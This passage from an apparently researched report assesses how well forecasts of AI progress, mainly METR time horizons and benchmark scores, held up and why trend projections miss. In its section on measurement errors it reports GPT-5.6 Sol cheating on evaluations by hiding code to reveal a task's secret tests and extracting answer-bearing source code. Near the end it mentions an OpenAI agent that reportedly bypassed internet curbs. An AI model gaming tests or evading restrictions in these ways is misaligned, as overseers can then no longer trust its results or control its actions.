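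Even an accurate projection of the share would not be enough to project the laboratory's pace. Suppose the work in the 26% used to take 26% of researchers' time, and Claude now does it without them. Researchers could then do 1.35 times as much, and by the formula above the laboratory would progress about 8% faster. That is far less than the acceleration METR measured, which is consistent with staff telling METR that most of it comes from AI assisting people in work they still lead.

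### OpenAI's research tasks

OpenAI said in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct the system and set the research priorities. OpenAI's next goal is to build an AI researcher by March 2028.

The task scores in *Research acceleration*, the OpenAI report described earlier, are easier to project than Anthropic's automation share. If the rise since March continues in a straight line, success on two-to-four-hour tasks will go from 46% in October to 66% six months later, and success on four-to-eight-hour tasks will go from 35% to 54%. An S-shaped curve gives 68% and 62%. The two curves give similar results because the scores are near the middle of the scale, where an S-curve is almost straight. These figures depend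 on OpenAI's choice of tasks and its own grading.

Ramez Naam interprets OpenAI's data as showing that the 80% time horizon of its models on real research tasks has stayed flat. The logistic curve that METR uses for time horizons shows how this can happen even while success rates double. The calculation below fits that curve to OpenAI's two groups of tasks, assuming typical lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

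| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 2.6-fold |
| 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

The success rate rose for long tasks while the curve became flatter, so the task length at which models are reliable hardly changed. The 80% values are rough because they lie far outside the range of the tasks used to calculate them. A change from 13 to 16 minutes would be very hard to tell from no change.

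Whether the reliable range or the 50% range matters more depends on how people use the agent. Suppose a researcher gives it a three-hour task, spends 20 minutes checking the result, and does the task by hand if the agent failed. At a success rate of 23%, this saves 21 minutes on average. At 46%, it saves 63 minutes, three times as much, although the agent still fails more than half the time. An unsupervised agent that has to complete ten such tasks in a row would almost never succeed at either rate. The time saved when researchers check the agent's work is probably the main reason a laboratory can speed up considerably while its agents' 80% horizon barely moves.

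### What independent experiments found

In the best-known experiment on individual productivity, METR recruited 16 experienced developers in early 2025 to complete 246 tasks on open-source software they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer with AI, according to METR as quoted by 4o4-ai, but afterwards believed that it had made them about 20% faster. People can therefore be wrong even about the direction of the effect, which is a serious problem for staff polls. The result doesn't show that AI slows down Anthropic's researchers in late 2026, because the models in the experiment were much weaker and the developers knew their own code unusually well.

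METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) said that in a follow-up trial, developers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI and new recruits about 4% less, though neither result ruled out zero effect. Many participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so the experiment probably missed the tasks on which AI helps most. METR thinks the true speed-up was larger than it measured. As AI becomes more useful, fewer people will agree to work without it, so this kind of trial becomes harder to run just when laboratories report their largest gains.

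Another test is to give agents a whole research question. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, published by Kirgis and colleagues in July 2026, describes two case studies based on unpublished research by people who knew the questions well. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Another run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, ended similarly. Two cases are far too few to estimate a growth rate, and Anthropic's newest internal models may do better. The failures resemble METR's experience with AI-designed evaluations, none of which it found useful. In these case studies, agents could already do the engineering, which is the part of the work that code counts and task scores measure best, but people still had to judge the quality of the finished research.

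## How accurate have dated forecasts of the near future been?

Most published forecasts of benchmark scores have looked about a year ahead, and some were too high while others were too low. Forecasters overestimated scores on a coding benchmark where models already scored above 70%, and underestimated them on several tests where scores were still low. Few published forecasts looked only six months ahead. Two prominent ones from early 2025 predicted faster progress than occurred, while the AI Security Institute's hacking trend of November 2025 predicted slower progress than occurred.

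### A trend line for coding agents

In February 2025 Govind Pimpale and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published a forecast for the beginning of 2026. They compared six ways of predicting a benchmark score. Two predict the score directly from a model's release date or its training compute. The other four first predict one of two general measures of ability, then convert it into a score. One measure is the Elo rating, which is calculated from people's votes between two chatbots' answers. The other is the first principal component, a single number that captures as much as possible of the differences between models across several benchmarks.

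Pimpale and colleagues backtested all six methods on 38 existing models, comparing each method's predictions with results withheld from fitting. They chose the method that goes from release date to Elo rating to benchmark score. It uses the trend in Elo ratings to predict the best model's rating at a future date, then a second curve to convert that rating into an expected score. An error in either step carries through to the result, but forecasters can estimate the growth rate from every rated model, even if only a few have attempted the benchmark.

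They predicted that at the beginning of 2026 the best agents would score 87% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults, and that agents with little elicitation would score 54%. The best score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*. The first forecast was therefore six points too high, which is a fairly large error compared with the progress models made. OpenAI had claimed about 72% in December 2024, so a forecast of no change would have missed by about nine points. Grading the second forecast requires a score from an agent with an equally simple set-up, so the 80.9% can't be used.

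### What 421 people expected of 2025

Human forecasters made almost the same mistake. Starting in December 2024, the website AI Digest asked people to predict several measures for the end of 2025, and 421 took part. AI Digest found most of them through its newsletter and posts on X. Half of the participants expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The participants' median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 88%.

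Epoch AI finds the shortfall slightly puzzling. The forecasters had good reasons to expect fast progress, since developers were training their models specifically for this benchmark and scores on other benchmarks had usually climbed quickly at this stage. One clue is that all the models Epoch AI has run on the benchmark have together solved only 87% of its problems, so a forecast of 87% or 88% required a single model to solve about as many as all of them combined.

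Forecasters' largest error on a benchmark was on Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from professional hacking contests. They expected the best score to rise from 35% to 62%, but Claude Opus 4.5 reached 82%, solving 32 of the 39 tasks that Anthropic ran. Of the few dozen people who explained their forecasts, some argued that the tasks were hard but didn't extend the existing trend. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores because they would draw attention to the danger.

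Two median forecasts were almost exactly right. On RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended machine-learning problems from METR, forecasters predicted 1.1 and the result was 1.13, on a scale where the starting code scores 0 and a strong human solution scores 1. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, they predicted 40% and the result was 40.7%.

Both the RE-Bench and FrontierMath forecasts involved some luck. The RE-Bench result comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven problems, and nobody had tested Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2, which might have scored higher. On FrontierMath, the best score jumped from 2% to about 24% when OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. Forecasts made before the announcement were much too low and later ones somewhat too high, so the errors partly offset each other in the overall median. The 24% was OpenAI's own figure, while Epoch AI,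 whose tests decided the final result, measured less than 19% for o3.

Forecasters could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Averaged over the five benchmarks, including the computer-use test OSWorld, 81% of these ranges contained the result, close to the ideal 80%. But all the ranges for a benchmark are checked against the same result, so this is a test on five results rather than hundreds. The ranges did worst on the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, where only 58% contained the result. The median forecast was $16 billion a year, and the outcome was about $30 billion.

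The survey's questions about dangerous abilities used the risk levels in OpenAI's safety framework. Forecasters gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk level for hacking, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The forecasters' error, measured as the average squared gap between probability and outcome, was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have got by saying 50% each time. They also gave a 40% chance of a higher level for persuasion, but nobody could score that forecast because OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework in April 2025.

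### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Ajeya Cotra came third in the survey, although she overestimated nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. On 14 January 2026 she published new forecasts for 31 December on her blog, Planned Obsolescence.

Cotra predicted a score of 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. She was essentially extending the trend, since the best score at the time was 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year, which gives 168.9 at the end of December. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, reported in July that the index was still rising at the faster rate it had shown since reasoning models arrived. An index value of 169 corresponded to a score of about 85% on FrontierMath, but Cotra adjusted this down to about 80% because progress tends to slow near the top of a benchmark.

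Her best-known forecast was the median of 24 hours for METR's 50% time horizon. By early March she thought this was far too low and guessed more than 100 hours for the end of the year. She explained on Planned Obsolescence that METR's suite contained 19 software tasks that should take people more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had completed 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. Agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler from very precise instructions, work that would take people weeks or months.

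Most of the revision comes from a newer starting point and a faster growth rate. Extrapolating from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in early February gives about 70 hours by the end of December at METR's growth rate since 2023, and about 160 hours at its rate since 2024.

The January forecast has not failed yet, but it is hard to score because models have become too capable for the test to measure precisely. METR's highest measurement in May, at least 16 hours, was only a lower bound. METR's newer tasks may allow a better measurement, but as Cotra noted in January, new tasks also change what the horizon measures.

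Cotra also gave five achievements about an 80% chance of happening by the end of 2026, and another five about a 20% chance. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she checked them on 13 August with help from two AI models. AI had clearly managed two of the likely ones: finishing a Pokémon game about as well as a ten-year-old and solving the hardest problem of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. It had probably managed a third, making a simple story game. It was unclear whether AI could plan a child's birthday party, and it seemed close to making a coherent four-minute video. Of the unlikely ones, it had arguably produced mathematics worthy of a top journal, though several people doubted that it could write the paper well enough. It was still far from being able to organise a wedding for 100 guests.

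These results are already close to what her probabilities implied for December, which was four likely achievements and one unlikely one. Because so many came early, Cotra estimates that AI reached such milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted. This may be partly because she chose achievements that were easy to specify, which tend to be easier for AI.

### Panels of experts and superforecasters

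The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, the public and superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records). Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked them to predict the longest 80% time horizon by the end of the year. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for the experts and 3.5 hours for the superforecasters. The longest horizon when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, which was more than four-fifths of the increase the experts expected by December.

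The experts' median is very close to the long-run trend. An 80% horizon of 1.5 hours on 20 April would grow to 3.6 hours by the end of December at METR's original doubling time for 80% horizons, 204 days. It would grow to 6 hours at the AI Security Institute's more recent estimate of the doubling time, 4.2 months.

The starting point matters more here than the choice of growth rate. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview almost two weeks before the survey opened, so the best existing model already had twice the question's baseline horizon. From Mythos Preview's 3.1 hours, the same two doubling times give about 8 and 13 hours at the end of the year. The panel's forecast can still come true, but only if the longest 80% horizon has barely grown since May.

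The panel also predicted when a model would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster said 2028. Even with the slower doubling time, the trend from Mythos Preview reaches eight hours in January 2027, so it will be clear fairly soon whether the experts were right to expect a slowdown.

Experts' median forecast in an earlier survey has already proved far too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports forecasts made in November and December 2025 for the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched the 2030 forecast by scoring 33%, which the institute accepts as a minimum for the final result.

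The jump was less dramatic than it looks, because the section had only 15 problems. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that four earlier models had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, or 33%. With so few problems, that score is compatible with a true success rate of about 15% to 58%, and the lower end is close to the experts' forecast.

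Earlier forecasts were also too low. Forecasters in the 2021 contest run by Jacob Steinhardt's group at Berkeley expected far less progress in mathematics than models achieved within a year. In a September 2025 paper, the Forecasting Research Institute found that both experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on three benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

### Forecasts that were too fast

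In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made one of the few forecasts due within six months. He said at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* that AI would be writing "90 percent of the code" in three to six months and might write essentially all of it in twelve. He added that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and make the main design decisions.

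He did not say whose code he meant. If he meant code everywhere, the forecast depended on adoption as much as on ability, because companies and programmers far from the frontier would have had to change how they worked within half a year. If he meant Anthropic's own code, the forecast can be checked against the company's figures. Anthropic says that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. By that count, Claude was probably still short of 90% eight months after the latest date he gave.

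The result also depends on which code counts as written. Programmers throw away much of the code an AI produces, such as test scripts and failed attempts, and counts of merged code leave it out. Claude's share of all code written at Anthropic could therefore have passed 90% earlier. Amodei was right that the share would rise very quickly, but it rose more slowly than he forecast under the interpretations that public figures can test. His forecast would have been much easier to check if it had named the company and the method of counting.

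*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, made many numerical predictions, which its creators later graded in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026). They estimated that measured progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, so a change expected to take ten months took about fifteen. Most of the scenario's qualitative predictions, such as that coding agents would be impressive but unreliable, were on schedule.

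The 65% depends on how the group combined the results. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which grew mostly as expected. The group first averaged within each category to keep those seven from dominating. A simple average over all 15 gives 75%, and the median is 84%.

The clearest miss was a short-range forecast. In the scenario, the best SWE-bench Verified score rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. By the end of the year it had reached 80.9%, still below the mid-year forecast.

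The accuracy of the time-horizon forecast depends on which curve is used. The graph that the group published in 2025 contained an error, and METR's 80% horizons grew at 66% of the pace it showed. They grew at 104% of the pace of a corrected curve from the same model. The corrected curve was fairly accurate for 2025, but it steepens sharply and reaches about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel predicted an 80% horizon of 3.4 hours for the same date. METR's May result was 3.1 hours, which is far closer to the panel's figure.

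The scenario's estimates of how much AI speeds up research were also too high, mainly because of another error about the starting point. Its creators later decided that they had overestimated the speed-up in early 2025. They were grading their own scenario, which would normally be a reason for suspicion, but the grade they gave was unfavourable.

### Forecasts that are still open

In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research predicts that by the end of 2026 AI systems will have a 50% time horizon of years to decades on software tasks that need few new ideas and whose results are easy to check. He expects their 90% horizon on the same tasks to be only hours or days. This doesn't conflict with Cotra's forecast of 100 hours, which is for METR's tasks, because those come with less precise instructions. Each forecast has to be graded on the kind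 of task it covers.

Greenblatt has also almost doubled his probability that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028, from about 15% to a little under 30%. Cotra gives a 10% probability to near-full automation by the end of 2026, which she defines as the leading company's progress slowing by less than a quarter if it dismissed its whole technical staff. Judging such probabilities requires many forecasts from the same person, to see whether events they call 10% likely happen about one time in ten, because no single outcome can show that a probability of 10% or 30% was wrong.

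Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 isn't due yet either. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt put its chance of coming true at about 6%. He gives the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but wishes it had been more precise and had included intermediate steps, so that outsiders could check whether it was on course before the final date.

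### Do simple trend lines beat experts?

In the few direct comparisons, a trend line based on recent data did at least as well as the median forecaster. On SWE-bench Verified, Apollo Research's method and the AI Digest survey were only a point apart. On Cybench, people who ignored the existing trend contributed to the largest underestimate. For the 80% time horizon, the recent trend implied much more growth than the experts expected, and within weeks one new measurement showed most of the growth they had expected. For the 50% horizon, Cotra later judged that her upward adjustment was in the right direction, but METR's trend since 2023 would have given a higher forecast.

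Only recent trend lines have this advantage. A forecaster who used METR's trend since 2019 would have predicted almost the same 80% horizon as the experts. The recent trend is also easy to favour now that its predictions have held up better, but in early 2025 METR's own researchers had little confidence in it.

Another advantage of trend lines is that mood doesn't affect them. Wiblin describes how the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents as "slop" in October 2025 and was astonished by them two months later. In the same period, many people considered GPT-5 a failure, although it was exactly on the existing trend. By the time Wiblin published a video explaining why experts expected slower progress, opinion had reversed, but the capability index had shown no comparable swing.

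Judgement is most useful where a trend line lacks relevant information. A person can see that scores on a benchmark are near the maximum, that a company has just announced a stronger model, or that the baseline in a question is out of date. The survey's forecasters knew that SWE-bench Verified had a ceiling and still predicted scores that were too high, so having the information isn't enough. An adjustment like Cotra's for FrontierMath would have helped them.

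Forecasters' long-run views about AI don't seem to matter much for their near-term accuracy. In the AI Digest survey, those who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 predicted faster progress on benchmarks than those who expected it later, but Epoch AI found no significant difference in accuracy between the two groups. A good record of predicting benchmark scores a year ahead is therefore weak evidence about who is right on human-level AI.

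AI models can't yet forecast scientific advances reliably. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 4,760 advances in eight fields. The models did little better than chance at predicting whether an advance would happen. GPT-5.4's predicted dates were a median of six and a half months too late, and fewer than a quarter were within six months of the actual date. The lateness may partly result from how the researchers chose the advances, since all of them had happened by March 2026, which left more room for predictions to be too late than too early.

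A similar bias affects which human forecasts people remember. Amodei's statement and *AI 2027* became famous because they were bold, and Cotra went back to her forecasts in August after a run of surprising results in mathematics. People have little reason to look up a dull forecast that came roughly true. The fairest evidence comes from surveys such as AI Digest's, where the questions were fixed in advance and every answer was reported, but there are very few.

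The table's 13 rows also don't amount to 13 separate tests of forecasting skill, because the results aren't fully independent. The outcomes for 2025 depend on a handful of models, one of which, Claude Opus 4.5, appeared only in late November. If Anthropic had released it six weeks later, the Cybench underestimate might have been smaller and the SWE-bench overestimate larger. Whatever made forecasters too cautious about one benchmark in 2025, such as better training for agents, probably affected the others too.

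A dagger (†) marks forecasts that looked more than six months ahead.

| Forecaster and date | Method | Prediction | Result so far | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest survey, from December 2024 † | Median of 421 people | SWE-bench Verified: 88% by end of 2025 | 80.9% | Too high |
| Same survey † | Same | Cybench: 62% | 82% | Too low |
| Same survey † | Same | OSWorld: 60% | 72.6%, after changes to the tasks | Too low |
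| Same survey † | Same | RE-Bench: 1.1 | 1.13 | About right |
| Same survey † | Same | FrontierMath: 40% | 40.7% | About right |
| Apollo Research, February 2025 † | Trend from release date through Elo rating | SWE-bench Verified: 87% in early 2026 | 80.9% at end of 2025 | Too high |
| Amodei, March 2025 | Personal judgement | AI writes 90% of code in three to six months | Over 80% of Anthropic's merged code in May 2026 | Too fast on this count |
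| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Scenario based partly on trends | SWE-bench Verified: 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Too high |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, late 2025 † | Panel median | LiveCodeBench Pro (hard): 14% in 2026 | At least 33% | Too low |
| Cotra, January 2026 † | Trend line | Capability index: 169 at end of 2026 | Still on trend in July | Not due |
| Cotra, January 2026 † | Trend adjusted upwards | 50% horizon: 24 hours at end of 2026 | At least 16 hours in May | Not due; she considers it too low |
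| Forecasting Research Institute experts, spring 2026 † | Panel median | 80% horizon: 3.4 hours at end of 2026 | 3.1 hours in May | Not due; probably too low |
| Greenblatt, for end of 2026 | Personal judgement | 50% horizon of years to decades on easily checked software tasks | No score yet | Not due |

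## Why can a trend that fits the past miss the next six months?

A projection can miss because it starts from the wrong level, because it uses the wrong growth rate, or because the rate changes afterwards. Over six months, the starting level is often the largest problem. If the time horizon is on a logarithmic scale, the three errors add up:

total error = error in today's level + 6 × error in the slope + effect of a trend break

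The slope is in doublings per month, and the other terms are in doublings.

METR's 95% interval for Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon, 8.5 to 55 hours, shows how uncertain the current level can be. The top is 6.5 times the bottom, or about 2.7 doublings. At one doubling every four months, that gap equals nearly 11 months of progress, which is longer than the six months being projected. Uncertainty about the slope adds much less. METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days, so six months brings between 1.1 and 1.7 doublings, a difference of a little over two months of progress.

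A forecaster can reduce the first error by starting the projection from the fitted line instead of the latest model's result, because the line averages out some of the noise in individual results. But this doesn't correct an error that affects all recent models in the same way.

### Errors in today's level

To measure a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it solves. Its January 2026 suite has about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that this left METR with little evidence for setting an upper limit on the model's ability. Longer tasks help set that limit. When METR (2026) increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, the upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3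 times.

A handful of tasks can still change the result a lot. When METR (2026) excluded the public tasks, which make up about 15% of the total, its estimate of Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to about 7. Most of the difference came from a few machine-learning problems. On four of these, Opus 4.5 had success rates between 0% and 50%, while Opus 4.6's were between 86% and 100%. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the high scores are probably genuine.

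METR's statistical model can also be wrong. Until March 2026, its fitting procedure mistakenly penalized steep curves, which made every AI model's curve a little too shallow. This tended to lengthen the 50% horizons of the strongest models and shorten those of the weakest. Removing the penalty cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

The way the curve is fitted also affects a model's measured horizon. When a model occasionally fails a very easy task, the fitted curve becomes shallower and crosses 50% at a longer task length. When METR altered Opus 4.6's data so that it succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better. Other reasonable ways of fitting the curve lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

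Changing the task suite changes both the measured horizon and its growth rate. On METR's old suite, GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of 138 minutes, and the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. Projecting six months ahead from those figures gives about 5 hours for February 2026. On the January 2026 suite, the same model had a horizon of 214 minutes and the doubling time was 131 days, which gives 9.4 hours. METR calculated these rates later, so nobody could have made exactly these projections in August. But the new suite nearly doubles the projection, and Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon in February was measured on that suite.

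METR changed its tasks again in November 2026. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. Forecasters who made projections on the January suite can't grade them directly against these results.

The scoring rules can affect the estimate even more. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. Sol hid code in trial submissions to reveal one task's secret tests, and in another task it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives a horizon of 11.3 hours (interval 5 to 40). Discarding the cheating attempts gives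 71 hours (13 to 11,400), because it leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

Counting cheating as failure can understate a model's ability, since the model might have been able to solve the task honestly, while counting it as success can overstate that ability. If newer models cheat more often, the choice between these rules also changes the trend's slope. Besides the Sol case, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes cheating in some apparently successful runs on long tasks.

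The table converts these errors into months of progress, assuming the horizon doubles every four months. The first row shows the full width of an interval, and the other rows show the difference between two estimates.

| Source of error | Models affected | Effect on the 50% horizon | Months of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice and number of tasks | Claude Mythos Preview | 8.5 to 55 hours | 11 |
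| Leaving out public tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours becomes 7 | 3 |
| Correcting the fitting mistake | Recent models | Up to 20% lower | 1.3 |
| Using another reasonable curve | Recent models | Up to 35% lower | 2.5 |
| Changing the task suite | GPT-5 | 55% higher | 2.5 |
| Changing how cheating counts | GPT-5.6 Sol | 11 hours becomes over 270 | Over 18 |

### Errors in the growth rate

The long-run growth rate is much more certain than any single model's horizon. In a note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) points out that its tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000. Across a range that wide, the slope barely changes whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds.

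A six-month projection relies on the recent slope, which is less certain than the long-run trend. The note mentions a concern from Tom Cunningham, also at METR, that the acceleration METR measured in 2025 could be distorted by a consistent error in its estimates of how long tasks take people, because it has no human timings for most of its longest tasks.

Suppose the estimates were accurate for the models of early 2024 but overstated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon by a factor of two, with the error growing steadily in between. One of the roughly eight doublings in the trend since 2024 would then come from the error. The true doubling time would be about 101 days instead of 89, and the six-month growth factor would be 3.5 instead of 4.2. In the series since 2019, which contains about 13 doublings, the same error would change the factor only from 1.9 to 1.8.

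There is some evidence that METR's measurements make recent progress look too fast. METR estimates that 80% of its researchers' guesses at a task's length are within a factor of four of the true value. Because the guesses are this noisy, the tasks that look longest tend to be ones whose length METR has overestimated. A rough correction lowers the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, although METR can't rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%. The correction makes little difference to models before Opus 4.5, so it would flatten the most recent part of the trend. The choice of fitting window can change a projection more than this correction does.

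### The August 2026 audit

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, set out to forecast AI milestones from public data and concluded that the data couldn't support the analysis. The resulting audit uses records up to 12 August 2026 on 62 AI systems (27 closed and 35 open-weight). It combines these with the systems' benchmark results, estimated training compute and the history of changes to the tests.

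Only seven of the 62 systems have both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. All the open-weight systems have compute estimates, but none has a METR horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 26 have horizons, but 19, including all those from 2026, have no compute estimate. The gaps depend on what companies disclose, so a forecaster can't treat them as random.

The audit also compares seven models that METR measured on both its old suite and its January 2026 suite. A model that was one doubling better than another on the old suite was, on average, 1.2 doublings better on the new one (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39). Dividing the old suite's doubling time since 2024, 109 days, by 1.2 gives about 90 days, close to the 89 METR measured on the new suite. Costa calculates that reliably detecting a 10% difference in scale would take about 31 models measured on both suites.

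METR supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the audit. By Costa's measure of concentration, the evidence is as concentrated as if it came from fewer than two equally represented sources. METR's results come from one set of tasks and can share the same mistakes, so they don't confirm one another as separate studies would.

In the audit, Costa argues that a dated forecast should state the exact version of the test, the agent software and computing budget, the method for linking old and new tests, and how the forecaster will check the result. Without those details, a narrow confidence interval around the date is misleading.

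Some parts of this criticism matter more than others for six-month projections. The missing compute data are a serious problem for projecting capability from compute, but they don't affect a trend in horizons over time, and Costa accepts that a model based only on release dates may still be useful. Changes to the tests do affect short projections, since METR introduced new suites in January and November 2026 and corrected its curve-fitting in March. The dependence on METR is a problem for projections of any length. Costa selected the 62 systems for the intended analysis, so the percentages don't describe all AI models. The audit also didn't test whether past projections had been accurate.

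### Breaks in the trend

The arrival of reasoning models is the clearest example of a lasting change in the growth rate. According to the essay *METR Time Horizons*, time horizons grew about 3.3-fold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year afterwards. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, late in 2024. A forecaster who kept using the old rate would have expected 1.8-fold growth in six months instead of 3.2-fold, which is too low by a factor of 1.7.

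A short projection therefore limits the error from a trend break, but it also makes the break hard to notice. A factor of 1.7 is well within METR's confidence interval for a single recent model, so a forecaster could easily mistake a break for noise, or the reverse.

Progress also looks uneven because models come out at irregular times. Lee notes that Opus 4.6's estimated horizon was twice that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. A steady four-month doubling time would give a 1.4-fold gain over two months. The same projection could have looked too high just before Opus 4.6 came out and too low a week later. Measurement error could also explain the jump, since the interval around Opus 4.6's estimate runs from 5 to 66 hours.

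Results on a pass-or-fail test can change even more abruptly. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network without a deliberately planted way in, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168 per run. AISI tested these OpenAI models without the public versions' safeguards.

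### Unreleased models and training pauses

Public charts miss some of the strongest models because companies may keep a model for internal use and METR doesn't measure every release. METR warns readers not to treat its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* as a complete record, and after the May 2026 update it still had no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. An evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks. Missing models can change estimates. At Anthropic, including unreleased models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9, according to thezvi.

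If companies always released models two months after finishing them, the public trend would be two months late but have the right slope. If the delay changes, the slope changes too. For example, if the delay grows from two months to four over a year, public models advance by only ten months' worth of progress in twelve months, and a true doubling time of four months looks like 4.8 months. If companies later release their models sooner, progress will appear to speed up even though their internal rate of progress hasn't changed.

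In August and September 2026, companies also slowed some of their work because of safety problems. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that OpenAI had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external hacking evaluations and paused riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* that OpenAI had stopped more work on its most capable models.

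A two-week pause has little effect on a six-month projection. If the horizon doubles every four months, stopping all progress for two weeks would make it about 8% lower at the end of the six months. A complete three-month stop would make it about 41% lower, which is roughly how much Opus 4.6's horizon fell when the public tasks were left out. The actual pauses covered only part of the companies' work, so they probably reduced capability less than complete stops of the same length would have.

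Release dates can shift more than capability does. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, but by November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI had been using the new models internally, according to thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. A public chart would show no new OpenAI flagship in October, then a larger step in November, even if the research had advanced steadily.

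A projection can also affect its own outcome by prompting a pause. If a company stops training its next model because a projection suggests the model is likely to be dangerous, the model won't arrive on the projected date, but the projection may still have been right about what would have happened otherwise. Forecasters need to state in advance which pauses would void their projection, so that pauses don't become an excuse for any forecast that turns out too high.

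### Do the errors cancel out?

Defenders of trend lines reply that most of these errors are small on a logarithmic scale. Between GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview, the measured horizon rose from two seconds to at least 16 hours, or nearly 15 doublings. An error of half a doubling is hard to see on a chart covering that range. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis supports this view, because doubling times barely changed even where the horizons changed by a factor of 2.3.

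This is a good defence of the growth rate. An error that doubles every model's horizon raises the whole trend line without changing its slope, so the line still correctly predicts that the horizon will grow, say, 2.8-fold in six months. The defence is weaker for projections about a fixed level, such as whether a model will be able to do 40-hour tasks by a certain date. With a four-month doubling time, an error of a factor of 2.3 moves that date by nearly five months, almost the whole projection period.

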